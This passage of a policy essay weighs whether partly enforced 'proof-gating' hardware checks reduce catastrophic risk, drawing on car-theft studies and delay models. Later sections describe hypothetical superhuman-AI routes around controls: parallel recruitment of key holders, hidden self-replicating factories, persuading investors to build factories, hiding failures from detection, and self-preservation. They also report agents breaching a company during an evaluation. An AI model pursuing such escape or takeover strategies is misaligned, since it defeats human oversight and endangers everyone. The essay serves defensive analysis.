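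Finding the right victim can also be expensive. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers a criminal who could profit from only one target in 10,000 and needs one attack in 20 to succeed. To choose his targets, he needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among the profitable ones than among the rest. Medical tests rarely come close to that ratio, even after decades of research.

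Someone looking for an ungated synthesizer has a similar problem, because he must find a machine that works, has no checker, and belongs to someone careless or corrupt. Herley suggests making such searches harder by adding fake targets. Police could do this by posing as sellers of ungated machines. If half the offers came from the police, a buyer who chose at random would have an even chance of being arrested on his first attempt, even though real ungated machines were still for sale.

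Herley limits his argument to criminals who want money. He says the weakest-link model applies again if the gain is unlimited or an attack costs nothing, and a group that wants to kill millions of people may see its gain as practically unlimited. Neglect also protects ordinary targets more than valuable ones. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who has to work on each victim separately will ignore nearly everyone and pursue the few worth most. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses therefore can't count on being ignored the way someone with a small bank account can.

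AI could make neglected targets worth attacking. The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on the economics of software flaws. An attack is worthwhile if the profit per victim, multiplied by the number of victims, exceeds the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. At $2 per victim, a criminal could make $10,000 from a program with 5,000 users. He wouldn't spend $50,000 to attack it, but he might if AI reduced the cost to $1,000. So the number of weak links that attackers ignore today may be a poor guide to how many they will ignore in future.

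### Barriers in a row

The calculations so far treat routes as alternatives, but a plot may also have to get past several barriers in a row. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled this for cyberattacks. If there are *n* independent barriers, each with a probability *p* of failing, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets past all of them is

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*.

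If ten barriers each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past them all is about 0.1 percent. Against a million attempts, 25 such barriers would keep the chance at about the same level. This is encouraging, because 200,000 times as many attempts require only two and a half times as many barriers.

In this model, a partly enforced gate is another imperfect barrier. If 30 percent of attackers can find an ungated synthesizer, the gate reduces the chance of a successful plot by 70 percent, provided the barriers are independent. They may not be, since a group with enough money or skill to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. The barriers must also be on every route, because an attacker can avoid a route with 25 barriers by taking one with only two.

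Lohn also considers barriers that attackers can always break eventually, but that give the defender a chance to detect the attempts. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 barriers, and each barrier takes about 20 attempts to break. If every attempt has a 5 percent chance of detection, the chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of barriers would reduce that chance to roughly one in 100 million. But the result depends on someone watching for attempts, and an attacker with an old synthesizer in his basement can make as many as he likes without being watched.

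### How long can a defender delay a project?

A government with a large budget can probably afford any route around a rule, so it may be more useful to ask how long the rule would delay it. Interdiction models calculate the longest delay a defender can cause with limited resources, assuming the attacker sees what the defender has done and chooses the fastest remaining plan.

Suppose a government wants to train a forbidden AI model in secret. It needs 18 months to build a data centre and 12 months to obtain the chips, and it can do both at once. Installing the chips and training the model takes another six months, so the whole project takes 24 months. If a rule increases the time needed to obtain the chips to 16 months, the project isn't delayed, because the data centre still takes 18 months to build. If the rule increases that time to 30 months, the project is delayed by a year. But if the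 government can obtain smuggled chips within 20 months, the delay is only two months.

In 2009 Gerald Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied a model of this kind to a nuclear weapons project that could use any of three methods to enrich uranium. One task was necessary for all three, and it was a good target however much effort the defender could make. This is a reason for those designing a proof-gating regime to look for steps that every plan shares, even if the regime can't cover much else.

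A delay helps only if someone uses it. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance each year of discovering and stopping an AI project, an extra year of delay would let them stop a fifth of the projects that would otherwise have finished, and an extra two months would let them stop about 4 percent.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

Car theft is a useful test of both views, because a thief who finds one car locked can easily try another. West Germany protected nearly all its cars at once. From July 1961, new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles needed an anti-theft device, and vehicles already on the road had to be fitted with one within a year. Manufacturers chose steering locks.

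Thefts of all motor vehicles were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960, according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994). Researchers had earlier mistakenly reported a 63 percent fall in car thefts, because the 1960 figure included motorcycles and the 1963 figure didn't. The rate of car theft continued to fall through the 1970s.

Some thieves may have switched to mopeds. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70 percent of West German vehicle thefts. Many small mopeds were exempt from the rule, which suggests displacement, the movement of crime to easier targets. But a thief can also wheel away a locked motorcycle, so the locks may instead have worked badly on motorcycles. Motorcycle theft fell steeply in the 1980s after a helmet law, and Webb found no sign that thieves had gone back to cars.

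Britain protected its cars much more slowly. Under a voluntary agreement with the government, manufacturers fitted steering locks to all new cars from 1971, but owners of older cars didn't have to add them. New cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, while the risk to older cars nearly doubled. Total vehicle thefts rose by 42 percent. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, an account of the British study, concluded that owners won't benefit much unless a whole class of cars becomes secure at the same time.

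Displacement only moves thefts from one car to another, so it can't explain why the total rose, and this is weaker support for the weakest-link view than it looks. Theft must have been increasing for other reasons, and it might have increased more without the locks. In 1973, only 37 percent of cars in London had them, and researchers expected this to reach 81 percent by 1980. During the 1980s, the rate of car theft in England and Wales rose by about a fifth, while the rate of theft from inside vehicles doubled. This is consistent with the locks starting to hold down the total once most cars had them, though other things also changed in those years.

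The locks seem to have worked mainly against casual thieves. From the late 1970s, police in England and Wales recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests more of the thefts were by professionals or were insurance fraud. This fits the cost-raising view, including its main weakness, since the locks did not stop the more determined thieves.

The contrast between West Germany and Britain suggests that a proof-gating regulator with limited resources should cover one class of machine completely rather than several classes partly. Waiting for old machines to wear out would repeat the British approach. But the two countries differed in many ways besides their rules on locks, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

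### Immobilisers in the Netherlands

Comparing new cars with old ones can be misleading. In the US in 1974, cars with steering locks made up 58 percent of those on the road but only 45 percent of those stolen. This implies that a car with a lock was about 40 percent less likely to be stolen than one without. But newer cars are also more likely to spend the night in a garage or a safer neighbourhood.

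van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, had a better way to separate the device from the age of the car. An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the right key, and the European Union required one in all new cars from October 1998. Manufacturers had already begun to fit them, in different years for different models. Van Ours and Vollaard studied 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, and allowed for each car's model, age and year of manufacture, as well as for general changes in theft over time.

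One study found that an immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 percent, while the risk to older cars without one rose by about 26 percent, an imprecise estimate. The study subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 percent, so displacement cancelled roughly a third of the benefit. If a third of the prevented thefts always moved to other cars, fitting immobilisers to half of all cars would cut total theft by about a quarter.

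Motorcycle theft was already falling throughout the period, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to motorcycles. Preventing each car theft cost about €1,500, much less than a theft costs society. *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* proposes that better security was a key reason why crime fell in most industrialised countries from the 1990s. That would be unlikely if criminals always moved to the next easiest target.

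The last cars made without immobilisers were stolen less often than older ones. Van Ours and Vollaard think this may be because they looked like the protected cars, so thieves couldn't easily tell them apart. A regulator could try to get the same benefit by keeping secret which old synthesizers now have a checker. This would deter an intruder who was afraid of wasting his only chance, but not an owner, who knows whether his machine has one.

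The protection weakened after about ten years, when thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, so it remained difficult for occasional thieves. A proof checker would also need updates as people learned to get around it.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The US never required immobilisers, and its experience shows that thefts can rise sharply when an easy method becomes widely known. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, immobilisers were standard on 96 percent of other manufacturers' 2015 models, but on only 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia models. In 2021 and 2022, videos spread on social media showing how easy it was to steal the unprotected cars. Insurance claims for stolen Hyundais and Kias rose roughly sevenfold between early 2020 and early 2023, while claims for other makes changed little.

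If existing thieves had switched to Hyundais and Kias, thefts of other makes should have fallen noticeably. More likely, the videos attracted new thieves, many of them teenagers who knew no other method. This comparison is less careful than the Dutch study, because car theft was changing for other reasons during the pandemic, but those reasons would presumably have affected other makes too.

In 2023 the manufacturers began offering a free software update. The institute later found that theft claims were more than 50 percent lower for cars that had it. Vandalism claims were higher, probably because thieves still broke in before discovering the car wouldn't start.

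The Kia thefts show that an easy, well-known route can attract new attackers as well as help existing ones. The budget example leaves out this effect, which supports the view that partial enforcement reduces risk by making attacks harder. If instructions for misusing a common type of old synthesizer spread online, closing that one route might stop most of the people who were thinking of using it.

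### When does each view hold?

Neither view is right for every kind of harm. The table sets out the conditions that favour each one.

| Condition | Weakest-link view | Cost-raising view |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | At least a few can pay for any route and have the skill to use it | Most are short of money, skill or knowledge |
| One success | Catastrophic | Limited, so fewer attacks mean proportionately less harm |
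| Switching routes | Quick and cheap | Slow, expensive or likely to attract attention |

Attacks with home-built drones mostly meet the conditions in the last column. Each attack might kill several people, and many attackers would be individuals with one plan and little money. A rule that stopped half the attacks would prevent about half the deaths, even if drones without a checker remained easy to find.

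Partial enforcement would probably delay secret training of a frontier AI model rather than stop it. Only governments and a few large companies could attempt such training, and they can pay for almost any way around the restrictions. But they can't switch quickly from one to another, because chips, buildings and power supplies take years to arrange.

Engineered viruses are the hardest case. One success could kill millions of people, and an attacker needs only one ungated synthesizer. The main reason for hope is that few people have both the motive and the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. While such people are rare, a partial mandate could reduce the risk considerably by stopping some of them or forcing them to ask for help from someone who might report them. If AI gives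 thousands more people the necessary skill, the same mandate will achieve much less. An AI that can search every route for itself would be even closer to the attacker that the weakest-link view assumes.

### False confidence

A partly enforced regime could even increase risk if it made people careless about other safeguards. In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers with a 0.1 percent chance each had a 63 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Closing one route left 400 of them and reduced the risk to 33 percent. But if governments then cut back on monitoring outbreaks and vetting laboratory staff, and each remaining attacker's chance tripled to 0.3 percent, the risk would be 70 percent, higher than before the mandate. The mandate would stop reducing risk once each remaining attacker's chance reached 0.25 percent, two and a half times the original.

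This danger may be greater for proof-gating than for ordinary security measures, because the word "proof" suggests certainty. An AI company might release a model it would otherwise have held back, reasoning that every new synthesizer has a checker. A minister might tell the public that the machines are now provably safe, which could be true of each certified machine but badly misleading about the risk to the country.

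The regime's own statistics could also mislead, because certified machines can report every command they refuse while ungated machines report nothing. In 1973, for example, British carmakers could have announced that thieves were taking far fewer new cars, even though the risk to older cars had nearly doubled. A regulator should therefore publish an estimate of how many ungated machines are still in use alongside the number of certified ones, and keep other safeguards in place until that estimate reaches zero.

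Partial measures still have value. Herley points out that if doing less than everything were the same as doing nothing, almost no single precaution would be worth taking. By that logic, West Germany would have had no reason to put locks on its cars while mopeds remained easy to steal.

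## Can the regime withstand a superhuman adversary, or only delay one?

A proof-gating regime with gaps could probably only delay an AI system that plans, persuades and engineers better than any human organisation. A regime without gaps might withstand one, but people would have to finish it before such an AI existed. A delay could still save them if they could notice the attack and respond before it succeeded.

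### Why a more capable attacker changes the odds

A proof about a certified machine can hold even against a superhuman AI. Omohundro says every security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and for the most sensitive infrastructure he would choose the widest class, which is anything that obeys the laws of physics. But even such a proof doesn't cover routes that avoid certified machines, and a more capable attacker would be better at finding them.

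Human attackers overlook many such routes. Suppose a regime leaves 20 routes to some harm, and a terrorist group has a 5 percent chance of finding and being able to use each one. A superhuman AI might have a 50 percent chance for each. If the routes are independent, these are the chances that the attacker has at least one:

| Open routes | Human group | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | More than 99.9% |
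| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |

Closing 15 of the 20 routes cuts the human group's chance by almost two-thirds but hardly changes the AI's. The percentages for each route are guesses, but the pattern holds for any attacker who is much better at searching. An AI that found several routes could also compare them and take the easiest, as assumed in the weakest-link view.

An AI could also recruit people in parallel. Suppose an attacker has to approach 30 key holders to find three who will sign a forbidden order, and anyone who reports the approach takes a week to do so. A person who approached one key holder a day would have 23 left when the first report could arrive. An AI could contact all 30 in one morning and might have the three signatures by the afternoon. A compulsory wait of a few weeks before a signed order takes effect would remove most of this advantage, because the reports would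 arrive before the machine ran.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. This is evidence that agents can act outside the bounds their developers intended, but not that they have superhuman capability, because human hackers also break into companies and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days.

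### An AI outside the infrastructure

The 2024 discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong turned to an AI that avoids human infrastructure altogether. A commenter asked Omohundro whether he thought he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that he was trying to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. He said that if people had provable protections for the hardware that AI runs on, they could put hard limits on AIs' computing power and ability to copy themselves.

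The commenter said this could be useful but would be "a partial solution at best", because an AGI with goals hostile to people could act "outside of all of our infrastructure". If the commenter were that AGI, they would hide underground or off the planet and let self-replicating factories develop whatever was needed to take over. The commenter said this would require decent robots to start with, but that robotics seemed to be speeding up along with AI.

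*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post by Seth Herd, makes a similar argument about people who control an obedient AGI. Anyone willing to build factories underground, or as far from Earth as necessary, could prepare in secret, and whoever went all out first would probably win. Herd saw some hope if a few AGI owners with similar values acted together before others caught up.

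Omohundro agreed that an AGI hiding itself was a "potentially huge" issue. His answer was a safe end state in which all AIs operate under "a single proven infrastructure", and he thought the risk would be highest before the world reaches it.

He described the end state further in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. The proven infrastructure would include factories as well as data centres. People would be free to do what they liked as long as they didn't harm each other or the infrastructure. He thought such a world could set absolute limits on total computing power, AI autonomy, self-improvement and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules).

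If the world ever reached this state, which amounts to full coverage, the hidden factory would be much harder to start, because every robot that could dig the tunnel or assemble the first machine would have a checker. But this would protect people from a hidden AI only if none had started during the decades it took to replace old machines. Omohundro explains how the world could stay safe after the transition, but the transition itself remains the main problem.

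### Sensors that keep secrets

For the transition, Omohundro suggests a network of sensors that would reveal hidden AIs and nothing else. A sealed box in a desert might measure heat and vibration, check the readings against a rule that several governments had approved, and send a message only if they matched it. Each government could check a proof that the box couldn't transmit anything else. A country with a missile base nearby could then accept the box without revealing the base.

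This use of proofs is attractive because secrecy is one of the main reasons governments refuse inspections. However, somebody would have to write a rule describing what a hidden AI looks like from outside, and an AI that knew the rule could design a site that didn't match it. A broader rule would catch more sites but raise more false alarms. A network with one sensor for every 100 square kilometres of land would need about 1.5 million sensors. If each gave one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would face more than 400 false alarms a day.

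The network would also depend on every country accepting the boxes, and it wouldn't cover the seabed or space. Omohundro presented the idea tentatively, saying that this kind of technology "might allow" treaties to prevent hidden AIs and that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

### No second try

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people must control a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try, because failure would kill everyone. He also thought that such an AI would soon stop depending on human infrastructure.

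*Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes his usual example. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines. This plan requires a DNA order, which a proof-gating regime would control early. But Yudkowsky calls the plan a lower bound, meaning that a superhuman AI would do at least this well and probably find something better, so closing that route wouldn't reassure him.

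In May 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He compares the problem to projects that had only one chance to succeed, and two of his examples fit proof-gating closely.

In November 1982, NASA sent a software update to protect the battery of Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so nobody could undo the mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts have the same weakness. People are supposed to correct bad rules by voting on new ones, but a bad update could break the voting procedure. If all the world's AIs ran on a single infrastructure, no separate system would be left from which to repair it.

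France built the Maginot Line to delay a sudden German invasion until its army could get into position. French commanders defended the Ardennes forest less heavily because they thought the Germans would need at least three days to get through it, and more probably a week. In May 1940 German tanks reached the river Meuse beyond the forest on the third day and crossed it on the fourth, and France surrendered the following month. The French were right that the forest would slow the Germans down, but they overestimated the delay.

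Trying things on weaker AI systems can improve the odds that the first attempt at the whole project succeeds, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't provide a second attempt. He was replying to people who expect to learn from weaker systems before they have to face a dangerous one, and he argued that an army can fight many small battles and still get only one war. Earlier experience can also mislead, as it did when France's lessons from the First World War made its generals confident of things that were no longer true.

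His examples also give some support to his critics. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours had leaked into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded. The engineers knew all the relevant physics and still didn't foresee it. An AI building its first hidden factory would also be doing something new in conditions it couldn't fully test beforehand. If a failure exposed the AI, it would have only one try.

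How many tries it gets depends on detection. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and each failure has a probability *c* of getting the AI discovered and shut down. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − *c*)).

This comes to 36 percent if *c* is 20 percent, and to 85 percent if the AI is good at hiding its failures and *c* is only 2 percent. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if the AI can fail without being noticed while people must not fail even once.

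### Materials, experiments and construction

Other writers think that some obstacles would slow an AI however intelligent it was. *Contra EY* asks whether an AGI could destroy humanity without trial and error. In many fields, scientists lack data rather than ideas, and an AI that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow or a material to wear out.

Computation can replace some experiments. Yudkowsky points out that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they raise this doubt less often since DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had determined in laboratories. Its success is stronger evidence that AI can learn much more from existing data than that it can solve a new problem without data on it.

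Production is another constraint. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI could do without people only if it controlled the whole supply chain, including mining silicon, making chips, casting metal and assembling robots. Even with people's help, a factory needs about three months to process a wafer of advanced chips, and better planning can't shorten most of the steps by much.

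An AI would also have to copy a great deal. According to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself today is the entire economy. The essay proposes a smaller machine that would buy the parts it couldn't make. Buying parts is easy now that companies will produce custom ones from an emailed design. An AI could do the same, but it would leave a trail of orders. If each copy of a 100-tonne factory needed one tonne of bought parts, growing from one factory to 1,024 would take more than 1,000 tonnes. A regulator who controlled the hardest parts to make, such as chips, could slow this growth without finding the factories.

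Robots are scarce, too. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra puts production of humanoid robots at about 10,000 a year. If production doubled every year, the total built would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. For comparison, the world has hundreds of millions of factory workers. But Cotra leans towards thinking that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI could quickly make the existing ones much more useful.

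None of this protects people from an AI that can do enough harm without replacing the economy. Making an engineered virus requires a laboratory but doesn't require an independent supply chain. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait until it no longer depended on people to run power stations and chip plants. A person using an AI as a weapon would have no such reason, and neither would an AI that didn't care whether it survived.

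### How fast could AI-run industry grow?

If robots can do all the work of making more robots, industry can grow without more human workers. *The industrial explosion*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, describes the resulting feedback loop, in which robots build factories that make more robots. At first, robots might specialise in making other robots because that would be their most valuable use.

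Estimates of the speed depend mainly on the technology they assume.

| Case | Main assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy today | Growth of 3 percent a year | 23 years |
| NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory | A 100-tonne automated factory copies itself from lunar soil, using sunlight | 1 year |
| *The industrial explosion*, robot factories | Today's physical technology, with all human work automated | About 1 year |
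| *The industrial explosion*, nanotechnology | Tiny machines reproduce at speeds closer to those of living things | Days or weeks |

A doubling time of one year would be astonishingly fast by historical standards, since output would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. But nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, so the two one-year estimates are engineering judgements rather than measurements. The last row is much more speculative. Bacteria show that small things can reproduce quickly, but not that anyone could design useful machines that do so, or how many experiments it would take.

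An AI might be able to get its factories built openly. It could make itself popular, then persuade investors and governments to build robot factories for the profits. Satellite images would show the construction, but no one would see a reason to object, and by the time the factories could run without people, the AI might control everything it needed. Under proof-gating, the factories' robots would at least have checkers if the owners bought certified robots, which is another reason to gate robots early.

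### When does a delay help?

Let T be the time an attack takes from start to finish, d the time before somebody detects it, and r the time needed to respond. The response can stop the attack only if

T − d > r.

The time left after detection has to be longer than the response takes. The government in the last section needed 24 months to train a forbidden AI model. If outsiders detect the project after six months, they have 18 months left, which is plenty for a six-month response.

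Suppose a superhuman AI runs a similar project ten times faster and finishes in 2.4 months. Even if someone detects the project on the first day, a six-month response comes 3.6 months too late.

A tenfold speed-up of every step is a strong assumption, though. If half of the 24 months goes on things that intelligence can't speed up, such as pouring concrete and processing wafers, the project takes

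12 + 12 ÷ 10 = 13.2 months.

The AI could never get below 12, however clever it was. The next table assumes that outsiders detect each project a quarter of the way through.

| Project | Total time | Time left after detection | Result of a six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by people | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months to spare |
| Every step ten times faster | 2.4 months | 1.8 months | 4.2 months too late |
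| Half the time ten times faster | 13.2 months | 9.9 months | 3.9 months to spare |

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree largely about which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. The critics' case also depends on early detection. In the last row, if outsiders noticed the project only after eight months, they would have 5.2 months left and the response would fail.

By the same reasoning, a regulator facing a superhuman adversary should prefer delays that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as a waiting period that the hardware enforces or a shortage of a part that takes months to make. Suppose a rule would delay a human team by 12 months. If an AI can plan or persuade its way around the obstacle ten times faster, the rule adds only 1.2 months to the AI's 2.4-month project, for a total of 3.6 months. If the AI can't shorten the delay at all, the project takes 14.4 months.

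Defenders can also try to reduce r. AI tools could help them analyse evidence and find a hidden data centre, but courts, parliaments and diplomats would still take time to agree on what to do. Governments could save some of that time by deciding in advance what evidence would justify cutting off a site's power or refusing to renew its chips' licences. If this cut the response time from six months to two weeks, defenders would have enough time to respond even to a project in the middle row of the table.

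### Detecting something that keeps growing

A hidden factory that keeps copying itself becomes easier to notice but harder to stop as it grows. Suppose outsiders notice it when it uses 100 megawatts and it becomes too powerful to stop at 100 gigawatts (both thresholds are invented). That thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time left after detection | Six-month response |
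|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | In time |
| 1 month | 10 months | In time |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | Too late |
| 2 days | 20 days | Too late |

If robot factories grow as fast as *The industrial explosion* predicts, people would have years to act. If nanotechnology grows as fast as it predicts, a six-month response would almost always come too late. Better sensors would do little to change this. Detecting the factory at 10 megawatts instead of 100 would give defenders 3.3 more doublings to respond, which is more than three years if the factory doubles every year but only about a week if it doubles every two days.

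In another online discussion of hidden AI factories, one participant replied to another that defenders can grow exponentially too, so their position relative to the attacker needn't get worse. The other answered that the worst actors would start first, because better people would hesitate to cover the Earth or the Moon with military factories. Releasing a lot of energy in one place is also easier than building something that survives it.

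If both sides double at the same rate but the defenders start six months later, the attacker stays ahead by a constant factor. With a doubling time of one year, that factor is only 1.4, and the defenders may have begun with far more resources. With a doubling time of one month, it is 64. So the first part of the defenders' reply is quite good if industry grows at the speed of robots, and poor if it grows much faster.

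Defenders who obey a strict proof-gating regime might also grow more slowly. A critic of Omohundro's approach thought that requiring a proof for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. A hidden AI could skip the proofs. Making proofs easier to produce would narrow the gap, but defenders would still have to wait for people to write and agree on the specifications.

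### What is bought time worth?

If a partial regime can offer only delay, people have to use that time well. Omohundro takes this view of a pause in AI development. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and thinks the letter started a useful discussion but didn't slow development. He considers pauses unstable, so he expects at best "a short extension" of the timeline, which would have lasting value only if people used it to work out how to implement provable safety.

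The idea of slowing down became more prominent in 2026. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. These measures might give others more time to put checkers in machines, though they wouldn't install any themselves.

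The stock-turnover model gives a rough idea of how much an extra year would help. Once a mandate is in force, one more year removes about 18 percent of the remaining uncertified computers if their mean life is five years, and about 6 percent of the remaining uncertified industrial equipment if its mean life is fifteen. Before a mandate, the year removes none, because owners replace their old machines with new ones that also have no checker.

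A year would help much more if governments used it to deal with a small class of dangerous machines. If certified machines were ready for sale, governments could plausibly find and replace most DNA synthesizers in about fifteen months, which is how long American airlines took to reinforce their cockpit doors. Replacing drones and microcontrollers would take far longer, however fast AI developed.

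Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what a delay can achieve. In a 2021 discussion, he said that even if a handful of projects or major governments held back, somebody else would build AGI and kill everyone three months or two years later. If he is right, a pause among the leading companies would only postpone the disaster. But two years would be long enough to replace the synthesizers and agree on a faster response, and both could improve people's chances against whoever came next.

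In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer with experience in cryptography, questioned whether proof-gating could be an alternative to pausing. Omohundro's short-term aims, such as proving that a voting system works as designed, didn't seem to him to address dangers like AI-designed bioweapons. He also pointed out that cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler ideas of security. Omohundro answered that the modest aims were a first stage, needed before anyone could build more advanced protections.

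If Dai is right about how long the definitions will take, a short pause would end before the specifications were ready. So it is important to choose early targets with simple rules, such as a signature for each DNA sequence, and to control what companies do during the pause. If they stopped training new models but kept buying uncertified chips, the pause would end with more ungated computing power than it began with.
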